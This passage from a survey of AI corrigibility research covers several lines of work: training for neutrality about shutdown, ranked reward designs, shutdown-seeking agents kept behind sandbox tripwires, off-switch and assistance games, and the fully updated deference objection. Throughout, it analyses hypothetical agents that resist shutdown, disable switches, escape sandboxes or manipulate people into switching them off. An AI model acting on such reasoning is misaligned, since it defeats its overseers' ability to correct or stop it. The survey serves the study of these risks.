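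To train such agents, he and his colleagues reward an agent less each time it repeats a trajectory length, and prevent it from remembering which lengths it chose before. The agent therefore does best by varying the length at random. After tests on simple agents in small grid worlds, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) applied the method in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* to neural networks trained by reinforcement learning and to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

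*Towards Shutdownable Agents* measures neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each available length of life. Usefulness is the agent's score as a share of the best possible score for a life of that length, averaged over the lengths it chooses. The paper reports that the reinforcement learning agents were 11 or 18 percent more useful than conventionally trained ones, depending on the algorithm, and that the language models came close to the maximum.

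The researchers then put the language models in unfamiliar situations where they could influence when shutdown happened by giving something up. Training cut Qwen's average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell more sharply, from 59 percent to 1 percent for Qwen and from 53 percent to roughly zero for Llama. An agent that fully met Thornley's conditions would never give anything up to change its length of life, so the remaining average probabilities mean that both models still fell short.

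### A shutdown request as evidence

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) accepts Thornley's first theorem but doubts that it tells us much about catastrophes. He wants to know whether it would be hard to build an agent that shuts down on request when its actions are about to cause an existential catastrophe, but in the theorem's setting, nobody has asked the agent to shut down. He draws an analogy to his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting off the ground than leave it alone, but drops it when told to.

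He argues that a shutdown request gives the agent evidence that continuing may be dangerous. Suppose running is worth 10 to the agent, shutdown is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −1,000. If the agent puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent, running has an expected value of about 9. If a request raises that estimate to 5 percent, the expected value falls to −40.5, and the agent prefers to shut down. Such an agent can meet all six of Thornley's conditions and still cooperate.

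A request also gives the agent something new to care about. An agent that respects people's wishes may mind tampering with a button only after someone has asked it to stop. Such an agent violates Thornley's third condition without special training about buttons.

Both arguments assume that the agent has reasonably good goals. If the catastrophe is worth 0 to the agent instead of −1,000, running is still worth 9.5 after the request, so it resists. Soares and colleagues' satisfaction-maximizer, which researches the most effective drugs, would also learn little from people's protests. Thorstad anticipates this reply and says that anyone who makes it must defend the assumption that agents will be badly confused about what people want, or largely unconcerned with it, even after an emphatic warning. He argues that an agent that sometimes disobeys is very different from one that destroys humanity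 after people beg it not to.

Thornley's 2025 paper gives reasons to take that possibility seriously. Developers may reward the wrong behaviour, agents may learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards, nobody can yet check what agents have learned, and agents may start working against their developers partway through training. These claims are about how training goes wrong, so neither the theorem nor the counterexample can settle them. Thorstad has shown that the theorem alone does not establish that catastrophic agents will resist shutdown. But a safeguard meant for agents with unknown goals cannot depend on those agents caring about a request.

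Thorstad also objects that equal-length training can make an agent collect much less than it could. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short life or two in a longer one. An agent that always extends its life gets two coins, while a neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 1.5. Both get the maximum usefulness score, because each does as well as possible in whatever time it has. If the longer life offers 99 coins, the averages are 99 and 50, and the gap can grow without limit. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will either go to jail for tax evasion or not, and that either way they would be better off having kept the money.

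Thorstad says that Cullen and colleagues recognize that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. The objection so weakens the 11 and 18 percent gains as evidence that the method sacrifices no usefulness. A defender can answer that the safeguard is meant to cause this loss, since an agent that will work to prolong its life because it could achieve more has the motive that leads agents to resist shutdown. The loss also arises only when the agent controls how long it runs. If people decide that, a neutral agent can still do its best in the time they allow.

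### Five ranked rewards

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps complete preferences but gives up the idea that one task reward can also produce obedience. He begins with an impossibility result about worlds with three features. The agent can switch itself off, after which it earns no reward. It can rewire its reward so that every later step earns more than twice the highest ordinary reward. Some states are catastrophic for people but still earn the agent a positive reward. Nayebi concludes that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' button conditions across such worlds, because the agent earns more reward by continuing a catastrophe than by shutting down, and more by rewiring than by doing any ordinary task.

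His alternative adds up five rewards, with weights that put them in this order of priority:

1. **Deference:** the agent proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it or switch the agent off.
2. **Switch access:** the agent does not change the predicted chance that the off switch will work.
3. **Truthfulness:** every sentence the agent utters is true.
4. **Low impact:** the agent avoids irreversible changes, as measured by a version of attainable utility preservation, an impact measure.
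5. **Task performance:** the agent does its job well.

The weights ensure that success at the task cannot compensate for disobedience. Waiting scores 1 for deference, while acting without approval or shutting down unprompted scores −1. Suppose task performance can range from −10 to 10, and the weights on deference, truthfulness, low impact and the task are 73, 42, 41 and 1. Waiting then earns 2 × 73 = 146 more points for deference than either alternative. The most the agent could lose on the other three by waiting is 84 + 41 + 20 = 145, so waiting is always better.

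Nayebi's Theorem 1 states that every optimal policy then waits, preserves the switch, tells the truth, avoids irreversible changes and otherwise does its task as well as possible. The theorem assumes a single round, a limit on how much the task can matter, and an agent that finds the optimal policy. It also assumes that the five rewards are exactly right, which requires a reliable way to tell whether a statement is true and whether the switch works. It does not cover subagents, because a single round leaves no time to build them.

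The theorem is less of an escape from the impossibility result than it may seem. The agent still maximizes a single number, the sum of its five rewards. It obeys because the designer weighted obedience most heavily, and the one-round game has no action that changes the reward. The definition of truthfulness is also narrow, since an agent that misleads someone with carefully selected true statements still counts as fully truthful. And an assistant that waits for approval before every action would be slow to use.

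Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds and to rewards that a system has learned imperfectly. He proves that the chance of a violation stays below a bound that grows with the learning errors. The result requires each safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weighted maximum rewards, where the discount factor γ is the value of a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. The smallest margin is less than the fourth weight, and the sum is more than four times that weight, so γ must be below 1/9. Over ten rounds, the bound then multiplies the learning errors by more than 400 million. The guarantee covers only extremely impatient agents, which is consistent with the conflict between patience and safety that Thornley predicted in his third theorem.

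Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent. An agent can obey every command and leave people worse off, or help them while ignoring its off switch. To get both, he uses Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution.

When an attacker may have overwritten an agent's values, no computer program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any program, one can build an agent that sits idle while the program runs and violates corrigibility if it finishes. A perfect safety checker could then determine whether any program eventually finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do. The result does not rule out proving that a particular agent is safe. Nayebi also shows that checking arbitrary agents becomes practical if the checker looks only a limited number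 of steps ahead.

### Agents whose goal is to be shut down

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no incentive to get its shutdown button pressed, because an agent with that incentive might do harm to get shut down. In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Robinson give up that condition and make being shut down the agent's only final goal. To get useful work from the agent, its designers keep it from shutting itself down and offer to shut it down in return for completing tasks.

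The obstacle between an agent and its shutdown button can also serve as a tripwire for dangerous capabilities. If developers worry that an agent might learn to hack, they can lock the button in a safe that only a hacker could open. An agent that learns to hack will then open the safe and switch itself off. If they worry about the agent gaining internet access, they can put the shutdown instructions on a website.

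Goldstein and Robinson see two other advantages. Shutdown is easier to define and reward than human flourishing. It also gives the agent less reason to keep making sure it has succeeded, since an agent that has shut down can't do anything more. An agent told to make a thousand paperclips, by contrast, can never be completely certain that it has done so, and may go on using resources to check.

They accept that such an agent might manipulate people into switching it off. For example, an agent meant to draw cute animals could draw disturbing ones until somebody switched it off. They regard this as a failure that developers can survive and learn from. Developers might make the next version shut down slowly, first reducing its computing power until it can do no more harm, so that behaving badly is a poor way to reach its goal. This works if the provocation is a disturbing picture, but it is much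 less reassuring if a capable agent's first provocation is a serious attack, which was the case that worried Soares and colleagues.

The goal can also go wrong in less obvious ways. An agent might come to value pressing the button rather than shutting down, and disconnect the button so that it can keep pressing it. An agent that regards all its copies as itself might try to destroy the world to make sure none survive. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that their agent may not be corrigible in the broad sense, because it has a reason to resist anyone who tries to remove its shutdown goal.

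*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the tripwire with two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak enough that an agent with any worrying ability can escape it, and a simple shutdown button lies just outside it. The agent's primary goal is to press the button, and its secondary goal is to be helpful, so an agent too weak to reach the button pursues helpfulness instead. To detect skill at manipulating people, for example, designers could let the agent out of the inner sandbox if it solves puzzles about what other people are thinking.

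Conitzer then asked what it would take to prove that this arrangement prevents anyone from creating a dangerous AI. His informal theorem needs four assumptions:

- Every dangerous combination of abilities is preceded by a lower level that is already enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers will test an AI between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
- That AI will escape and press the button immediately.
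- The developers will then stop building stronger systems.

The proof takes one sentence, and Conitzer says the exercise is meant to show how strong the assumptions are. Formalizing the informal idea produced a list of what it had taken for granted. The third assumption could fail if earlier training taught the AI to complete all its objectives, because it might put off shutdown until it had finished the secondary task. The fourth depends on what people do, since a company whose product keeps switching itself off could repeatedly strengthen the inner sandbox until the AI is already dangerous by the time it can escape.

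### Corrigibility as a person's power over the agent

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, thinks the shutdown button was a misstep, because an agent indifferent to its button could still kill everyone to stop them interfering in other ways. He also doubts that researchers can secure the parts of corrigibility one at a time, which he compares to making an animal by building each organ separately. In 2024 he proposed making corrigibility the agent's only goal, so that no other goal competes with it. The agent would take on tasks because its principal, the person or group it answers to, asked it to. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) restated the proposal to cover foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI systems.

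Harms's verbal definition is that a corrigible agent robustly empowers its principal to fix flaws in the agent and in what it does. To formalize this, he defined power as the difference it makes when a person's actions express particular values. Draw two sets of values, *v* and *w*, independently from a fixed range of values that people might hold. The person really holds *w*. Now compare what happens if the person's action expresses *v* with what happens if it expresses *w*, and use *v* to score both outcomes:

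power = E[*v*(outcome if the action expresses *v*)] − E[*v*(outcome if the action expresses *w*)]

If the agent ignores the person, the two outcomes are the same and power is 0. Harms expected the highest score to go to an agent that did whatever the person asked for through their action.

A small example shows why it doesn't. Suppose a person has one of two possible sets of values, each equally likely. Each set assigns 1 to its own best outcome, 0 to the other's best outcome and −100 to ruin. The agent can tell what the person really values and can bring about any outcome. We can then compare an agent that always obeys with one that ruins the world whenever the person's action matches their real values, and obeys otherwise.

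| Agent's rule | First term | Second term | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obey | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ruin the world if action and values match | −49.5 | −100 | 50.5 |

The obedient agent always delivers *v*'s favourite in the first term. In the second it delivers *w*'s favourite, which is also *v*'s favourite half the time. For the ruinous agent, action and values match half the time in the first term, giving an average of 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 1 = −49.5. In the second term they always match, so the result is always −100, and subtracting it adds 100 points to the score. Since people's actions normally express their values, an agent built on this formula would normally bring about the −100 outcome.

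Arbital's warning against putting a negative sign in front of a utility function applies exactly here. Harms had included the subtraction so that zero would correspond to having no power. He found the flaw in 2025 while working on a toy problem at another researcher's request. No other researcher who read his work seemed to have noticed it, though he said that not many had examined the mathematics and that, as far as he knew, nobody else at MIRI had checked it seriously. He had warned readers from the start not to trust the formula.

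Dropping the second term fixes the example, since obedience then scores 1 and ruin scores −49.5. But Harms saw that the agent may then seize power while it waits for clarification, if a person's instructions are ambiguous and most of the values they might hold would be better served if the agent gained power. He also considered a more complicated formula that kept the subtraction, but decided it did not capture what he meant by power. He now recommends discarding the formalism except as a cautionary tale.

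He still defends the informal proposal. He thinks corrigibility is simpler than human values, and that people have a better chance of recovering from a near miss. But in an interview with Robert Wiblin, he called the plan "extremely dangerous" and said that slowing AI development would be much wiser. He also noted that effectively nobody was working on corrigibility full-time.

He has also become less confident about recovering from mistakes. He originally hoped that a nearly corrigible agent would help its developers find and correct its remaining flaws. He now points out that a small improvement in behaviour may require a large change to the system, or even a different design. A mechanic can repair an engine until it stops making a strange noise, then drive the car to check that the fault is gone. The equivalent test of a very powerful AI could be catastrophic, and without a much better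 theory of how minds work, developers might remove the warning signs without fixing the flaw.

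## Deference that comes from uncertainty about what people want

Most of the designs so far build obedience into the agent's rewards, preferences or goals. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, hoped it would follow from the machine's uncertainty about what people want. He claims informally that a machine will let people switch it off if its only goal is to satisfy their preferences and it is unsure what those are. A person who reaches for the switch probably has a reason, and the machine has no other goal that shutdown would prevent it from achieving.

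*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) lists Russell's three principles: the machine's only objective is to realize human preferences, it is initially uncertain about what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. An assistance game formalizes these principles by having a person and a machine share one payoff, which only the person knows at the start. An early version was called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The results below mostly assume that behaviour can reveal preferences.

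### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the idea to a single decision. A robot is considering an action worth *U* to a person. The person knows *U*, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- **Act:** it bypasses the person, for instance by disabling the switch, and takes the action. The payoff is *U*.
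- **Switch itself off:** the payoff is 0.
- **Wait:** it proposes the action and leaves the switch working. The person then either allows the action, for a payoff of *U*, or switches the robot off, for a payoff of 0.

Both players receive the same payoff, because the robot's aim is the person's utility.

Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. A rational person allows the action only when it is good, so waiting for the person's decision has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and the robot waits.

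Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This holds even for a very confident robot. If the action is good with probability 0.99, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9. The reasoning resembles the standard theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

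The result depends on the person's choice carrying information about *U*. If something presses the switch 40 percent of the time regardless of what the action is worth, as lightning might, waiting is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which is less than the 2 expected from acting, so the robot acts. The result also depends on the robot being uncertain about *U*. A robot that is certain the action is worth 10 gets 10 whether it acts or waits for a rational person, so it has no incentive to keep the switch.

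### People who make mistakes

If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *p*, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *p*) − 0.4 × 10 × *p* = 6 − 10*p*, which exceeds 2 only if *p* is below 0.4. The robot that is 99 percent confident waits only if *p* is below 0.01. When the stakes are equal on both sides, as here, the robot defers only to a person less likely to be wrong than it is.

Sometimes that is what people would want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. They also studied people who err mostly when little is at stake. In one version of their model, a person makes the wrong choice about 12 percent of the time when the action is worth 10 or −10, but 45 percent of the time when it is worth 1 or −1. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve, the advantage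 of waiting over the robot's next best option is:

(variance of *U*) × (average rise in the chance of approval per unit of *U*) − |mean of *U*| × (chance that the person overrules the robot)

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's choices track *U*. The second is the value lost to interruptions unrelated to *U*. A designer can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because in simulations a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence warranted produced less value for its user, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

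*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the bell curve and lets the person's error rate depend on whether the action is good or bad. If the person vetoes a good action with probability *v* and allows a bad one with probability *b*, waiting is worth 6 × (1 − *v*) − 4*b* in the running example. A person who catches every bad action can veto up to two thirds of the good ones before the robot stops waiting. A person who approves everything leaves the robot with 2, the same as it gets by acting. The last term of the formula printed in the paper's theorem mistakenly uses the chance of a right decision instead of the chance of a wrong one, though the proof doesn't repeat the error. With a faultless person, the printed formula would make waiting worth 2 instead of 6.

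Benavoli and colleagues objected that this model treats a mistaken person as someone who tries to minimize their own utility, and that its robot never learns what the person prefers. In their version, the person first sends the robot a set of choices, such as which of two amounts of butter makes the better risotto. The robot estimates the person's tastes from these and then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer. The main results still held in this version. In 1,000 simulations with 30 imperfect choices each, a robot that computed only a best estimate of the person's tastes never deferred, while robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

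They also considered options that a person cannot rank, such as two recipes where one tastes better and the other is healthier. In this setting, an uncertain robot facing a rational person never has an option that beats deferring. This result is weaker than the original theorem, in which deferring beats every other option, because acting without permission may also be unbeaten. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) extends the approach to the shutdown problem by adding a shutdown command to the person's message and letting the robot block or cause its own shutdown. Under the non-Archimedean utilities in its title, no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another.

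Asking can also have a cost. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites Freedman and Gleave (2022) as showing that the main results hold only if human feedback is free. In the running example, the robot still waits if a question costs less than 4. But Benavoli and colleagues proved that a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person, once messages have a cost.

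### Listening without obeying

Russell illustrated the game with Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice approves 60 percent of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average.

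*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) makes Rob more confident, with his estimate of the booking's value ranging from −10 to 90. Booking outright is then worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5. If Alice's answer is misleading with probability *e*, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*e*, so Rob stops asking once *e* exceeds about 1.2 percent. Her answer could be misleading because Rob mishears it, or because she lies or deceives herself about what she wants. However small the chance of a misleading answer, Rob will book without asking if he is confident enough.

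In this example, with a 2 percent error rate, hearing Alice's answer and then deciding freely is worth 40, the same as booking outright, because Rob would book whatever she said. Deferring is worth slightly less because it commits Rob to her answer. The theorem about the value of information therefore supports listening to people, but obeying them only if their answers are reliable enough.

An agent may even refuse to learn what people want. The theorem, as the statistician I. J. Good proved it in 1967, applies to agents that maximize expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs correctly. Neth points out that an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse free information because it could be misleading. An agent that suspects it will update incorrectly may also refuse it, and a realistic machine has reason to suspect this, since exact updating is computationally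 intractable in general.

Neth sees a dilemma for Russell's larger goal of provably beneficial AI, because a guarantee based on strong assumptions may not cover the machines people build, and one weak enough in its assumptions to cover them guarantees little. The 2016 paper had already shown that human error weakens deference. Neth adds that very little error is enough to do this when the machine is confident, so whether it defers depends on its prior, the beliefs it starts with. The proposal was attractive because nobody knows how to write down the right reward function, but a prior over human preferences may be just as hard to get right.

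### An error in the machine's own model

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* shows that a programming mistake can stop a robot from deferring to a person. In his example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 to the person or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In one robot out of ten, a sign error turns the −50 into 54. The faulty robot believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, both better than 1, so nothing the person does can persuade it to choose the safe action.

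The faulty robot causes a loss of 50 in 5 percent of cases, an average loss of 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2 to the person, so the expected result is negative whatever instructions the person gives. Adding a shutdown option worth 0 does not help, because the faulty robot has no reason to take it. If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown command, the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys. The expected result rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route that avoids the shutdown button, it will, and the expected result is negative again.

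This is a serious problem because people need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong. Carey wanted a small shutdown module that programmers could verify separately and that would work despite large errors elsewhere. He thought it feasible to describe such a system within an assistance game, but uncertainty about preferences alone does not provide one.

### What each side knows

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant to the decision. Garber and colleagues dropped this assumption while keeping the person perfectly rational and the payoff shared. In their main example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are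 equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and approve on version 2.0, where it is 2. The overall average is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the user's answers stay the same, but the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even when the user is perfectly rational.

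If one side knows everything the other knows, it can make every decision. But Garber and colleagues found that giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asked when the user knew only the first digit of the version number. When the user knew the full number, the assistant stopped asking about one type of code. The extra information made a better joint plan possible, and that plan required the assistant to act alone in some cases. Giving the assistant less information can also make it defer less.

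More communication can also reduce deference. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which letting the assistant send one more kind of message changes its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting. This happens only when messages are limited, because an assistant that can tell the user everything it has observed can always defer without loss.

None of this harms the user in the model, because the best joint plan is defined as the one with the highest payoff. But someone supervising such a system may be unable to distinguish an assistant that bypasses its user for the user's benefit from one that does so because its goals are wrong. Nayebi's single-round guarantee uses this version of the game, but ranks a separate reward for deference above the task.

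### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about *U* only by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the running example, waiting for a person who errs 10 percent of the time is worth 5. Disabling the switch would be worth 5.5 if the robot could then study the person's preferences and err only 5 percent of the time.

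MIRI made this the basis of a general objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that defers because people know something it doesn't has no reason to defer once it has learned what they know. If it can foresee that point, it may resist shutdown now to finish learning and act on the result later. Garber and colleagues proved a related result for their game. If the person can communicate everything they have observed, there is a best joint plan in which the assistant never defers.

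Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with a machine that has three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer rushes to switch it off. The machine concludes that blue paperclips were wrong. It expects that letting people switch it off would be better than guessing between the other two theories, since people will pursue whatever they really want. But it expects to do better still by resisting, finding out which remaining theory is right, and filling the universe with red paperclips or yellow staples. People want neither, but the machine can't discover this because none of its theories allows for it.

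In an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published, Russell replied that the example depends on an absurd prior that gives zero probability to everything except three kinds of office supplies. He said a machine with a broad prior would ask permission, act cautiously and keep observing. Even if its prior excluded people's exact preferences but included a close approximation, people might get 99.9 percent of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. He also argued that finding a method for learning preferences is real progress, just as writing a correct square-root algorithm is progress over guessing the root of a huge number.

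Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2015 corrigibility paper, answered that a machine stops learning when further evidence is no longer worth the effort of collecting it, which can happen before the machine is certain. He expected any learning rule that people currently know how to state to settle on values far from true human ones. He said that people would have no need to switch off a machine with a perfect rule and no way to correct one whose rule was slightly wrong.

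*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives a small formal example in which a machine learns from a person's action but stays uncertain about their goal, because the action is optimal under two different goals. Suppose a person walks to the kitchen, which is the single best action if they want tea and one of two equally good actions if they want coffee. Even if the person is perfectly rational, a machine that began with equal probabilities can raise its probability for tea only to two thirds from this observation. The remaining uncertainty gives the machine a reason to defer only if it expects to learn something new from the person's use of the switch.

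Astral Codex Ten traced the disagreement to whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that could not be corrected. If the machine's hypotheses include the true preferences and it learns about them correctly, its eventual refusal to defer may serve people well. If its hypotheses leave them out, the machine can resist correction for as long as it runs, as Carey's faulty robot does. The off-switch theorem still holds, but the objection undermines the hope that uncertainty could protect people from mistakes in the machine's prior. Soares and colleagues had made much the same point in 2015 with their satisfaction-maximizer, whose instructions for learning what to maximize were wrong.

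### Solving a large assistance game

For years there was also the practical objection that nobody could solve an assistance game of realistic size. The machine must plan while uncertain about the goal, which is computationally hard, and it needs an accurate model of how people behave. Earlier experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10<sup>400</sup>. An assistant helps a person build a house in an environment based on Minecraft, a video game about placing and breaking blocks, but only the person can see the plan. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal and lose 1 for each incorrect one.

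PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing, because an assistant that does not know the plan mostly puts blocks in the wrong place early in training. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts what the finished house will look like and what the person will do next, and a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses these predictions to plan.

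The researchers first tested the assistants with a simulated person, on houses not used in training. Working alone, the simulated person completed 71 percent of the house with 200 building actions. The best PPO assistant built about 7 percent of the house itself and reduced the person's actions to 191. AssistanceZero built 27 percent, reduced the person's actions to 158 and raised completion to 80 percent.

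Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained to predict human building and then to imitate an expert helper, a process that resembles the early stages of training for commercial chatbots. They tested both with a more realistic simulated person, who needed 245 actions when building alone. The imitating assistant reduced that number by about 4, and AssistanceZero reduced it by about 66. Real participants built the same house alone and with each assistant, in random order after a practice round. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. AssistanceZero also significantly reduced the number of building actions participants needed.

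Participants were impressed by how the assistant responded to correction. When it built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it worked out the right height and removed the rest. Russell's informal claim predicts this behaviour, since the assistant treated interference as evidence about what the person wanted. But the game had no off switch to disable, and the training houses came from the same collection as the test houses, so the assistant began with a reasonably good prior. The experiment counters the objection that large assistance games are unsolvable, but it does not test what happens when the prior is badly wrong, the case on which Russell and Yudkowsky disagree.

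## Learning values from behaviour

Most results on assistance games assume that a person's behaviour can reveal what they want. How much it reveals depends on the machine's prior assumptions about people.

The informal proposal is that a machine should learn human values because nobody can write them all down. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) explains that programming values directly is very difficult and mistakes could be serious, so several researchers had suggested that machines learn values as they develop, as children do. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary device that brings about any outcome its user specifies. A wheelchair user whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks the device to move the mother as far as possible from the building's centre. The building explodes and throws the mother's body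 into the air. If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it contains the wisher's entire morality.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

People also want things they would not want if they were better informed. The most ambitious version of the proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), tries to account for this. In its opening example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky called this Fred's volition. He proposed that a machine do the same for everyone, asking what people would wish for if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. The machine would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed.

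Yudkowsky named three problems that could arise in extrapolating what people would want. Spread is unpredictability in what a person would come to want. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Agreement would depend on the strength and clarity of preferences as well as the number of people who held them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. Preventing an outcome would take less agreement than bringing one about. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, the machine would call a programmer or shut itself down.

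None of these quantities had a formula. Yudkowsky called them ad hoc, and described the extrapolation only as "something complicated" that the machine does with its knowledge of a person's brain. He pointed out that calling a process extrapolation doesn't make it one, since someone could use the label for a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves. He also warned that arguing about what a machine should want is "easy, fun, and distracting". According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he considered the proposal obsolete almost immediately, and critics objected that human values might never converge.

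In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a computer emulation of a person in a hypothetical environment with access to powerful resources. An AI's goal would be whatever values the emulated person eventually settled on. He thought this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results, though he did not consider it an adequate solution. The proposal leaves all the philosophical work to the emulated person and requires an emulation to start from.

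Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* similarly defines the utility of a world as how good a given person would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. This leaves open how a machine should calculate the effect of its actions on that utility, and the entry proposes delegating that problem to the machine too.

June Ku attempted a more detailed version, summarized in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*. It starts from mathematical models of the world and of every adult human brain, assigns each brain a rational utility function, and combines these using a social welfare function, a rule for turning many people's utilities into one. Ku specified how to identify the standards by which a person would revise their own values, but not what those standards are. Her definition, like Christiano's, assumes a detailed brain model, which nobody has.

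### Inferring rewards from actions

Researchers can observe what people do even without a model of anyone's brain. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a policy and tries to infer the reward function behind it, while reinforcement learning looks for a policy that earns a high reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the inverse problem formally in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes their two motives, to model how people and animals learn and to give machines reward functions for useful tasks. They expected a reward function to describe behaviour more compactly than a policy does. For example, a driver's wish to reach the airport quickly and safely still applies on an unfamiliar road, where a memorized list of turns is useless.

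Pieter Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004 that a machine can imitate an expert without identifying the expert's reward function. It can instead match the features that the expert's behaviour produces, such as time spent in the correct lane. A machine meant to learn a person's values, however, has to find the reward that the person cares about.

To learn values from behaviour, a machine needs a behavioural model, a rule that connects rewards to actions. In the simplest model, people always act optimally. In another, called Boltzmann rationality, they make mistakes but choose better actions more often. Suppose taking the train to work is worth 2 to a commuter, taking the bus 1 and walking 0. In a standard version of the Boltzmann model, the probability of each choice is proportional to *e* raised to its value, so the commuter takes the train 67 percent of the time, takes the bus 24 percent and walks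 9 percent. A machine that uses this model can work backwards from these frequencies to the differences in value between the options.

### One policy, four explanations

People make systematic mistakes, so a machine may have to infer how rational someone is as well as what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They modelled a person as a reward function and a planner, which takes any reward function and produces a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and bad habits. An explanation of the person's behaviour is a planner and a reward function that together produce the observed policy.

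Suppose Maria always eats cake at home and fruit at the office. At least four explanations fit:

| Maria's planner | Reward at home | Reward at the office | What a machine should serve her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | cake 1, fruit 0 | cake 0, fruit 1 | Cake at home, fruit at the office |
| Picks the lowest reward | cake −1, fruit 0 | cake 0, fruit −1 | Fruit at home, cake at the office |
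| Ignores rewards and follows a fixed routine | 0 for both | 0 for both | Anything |
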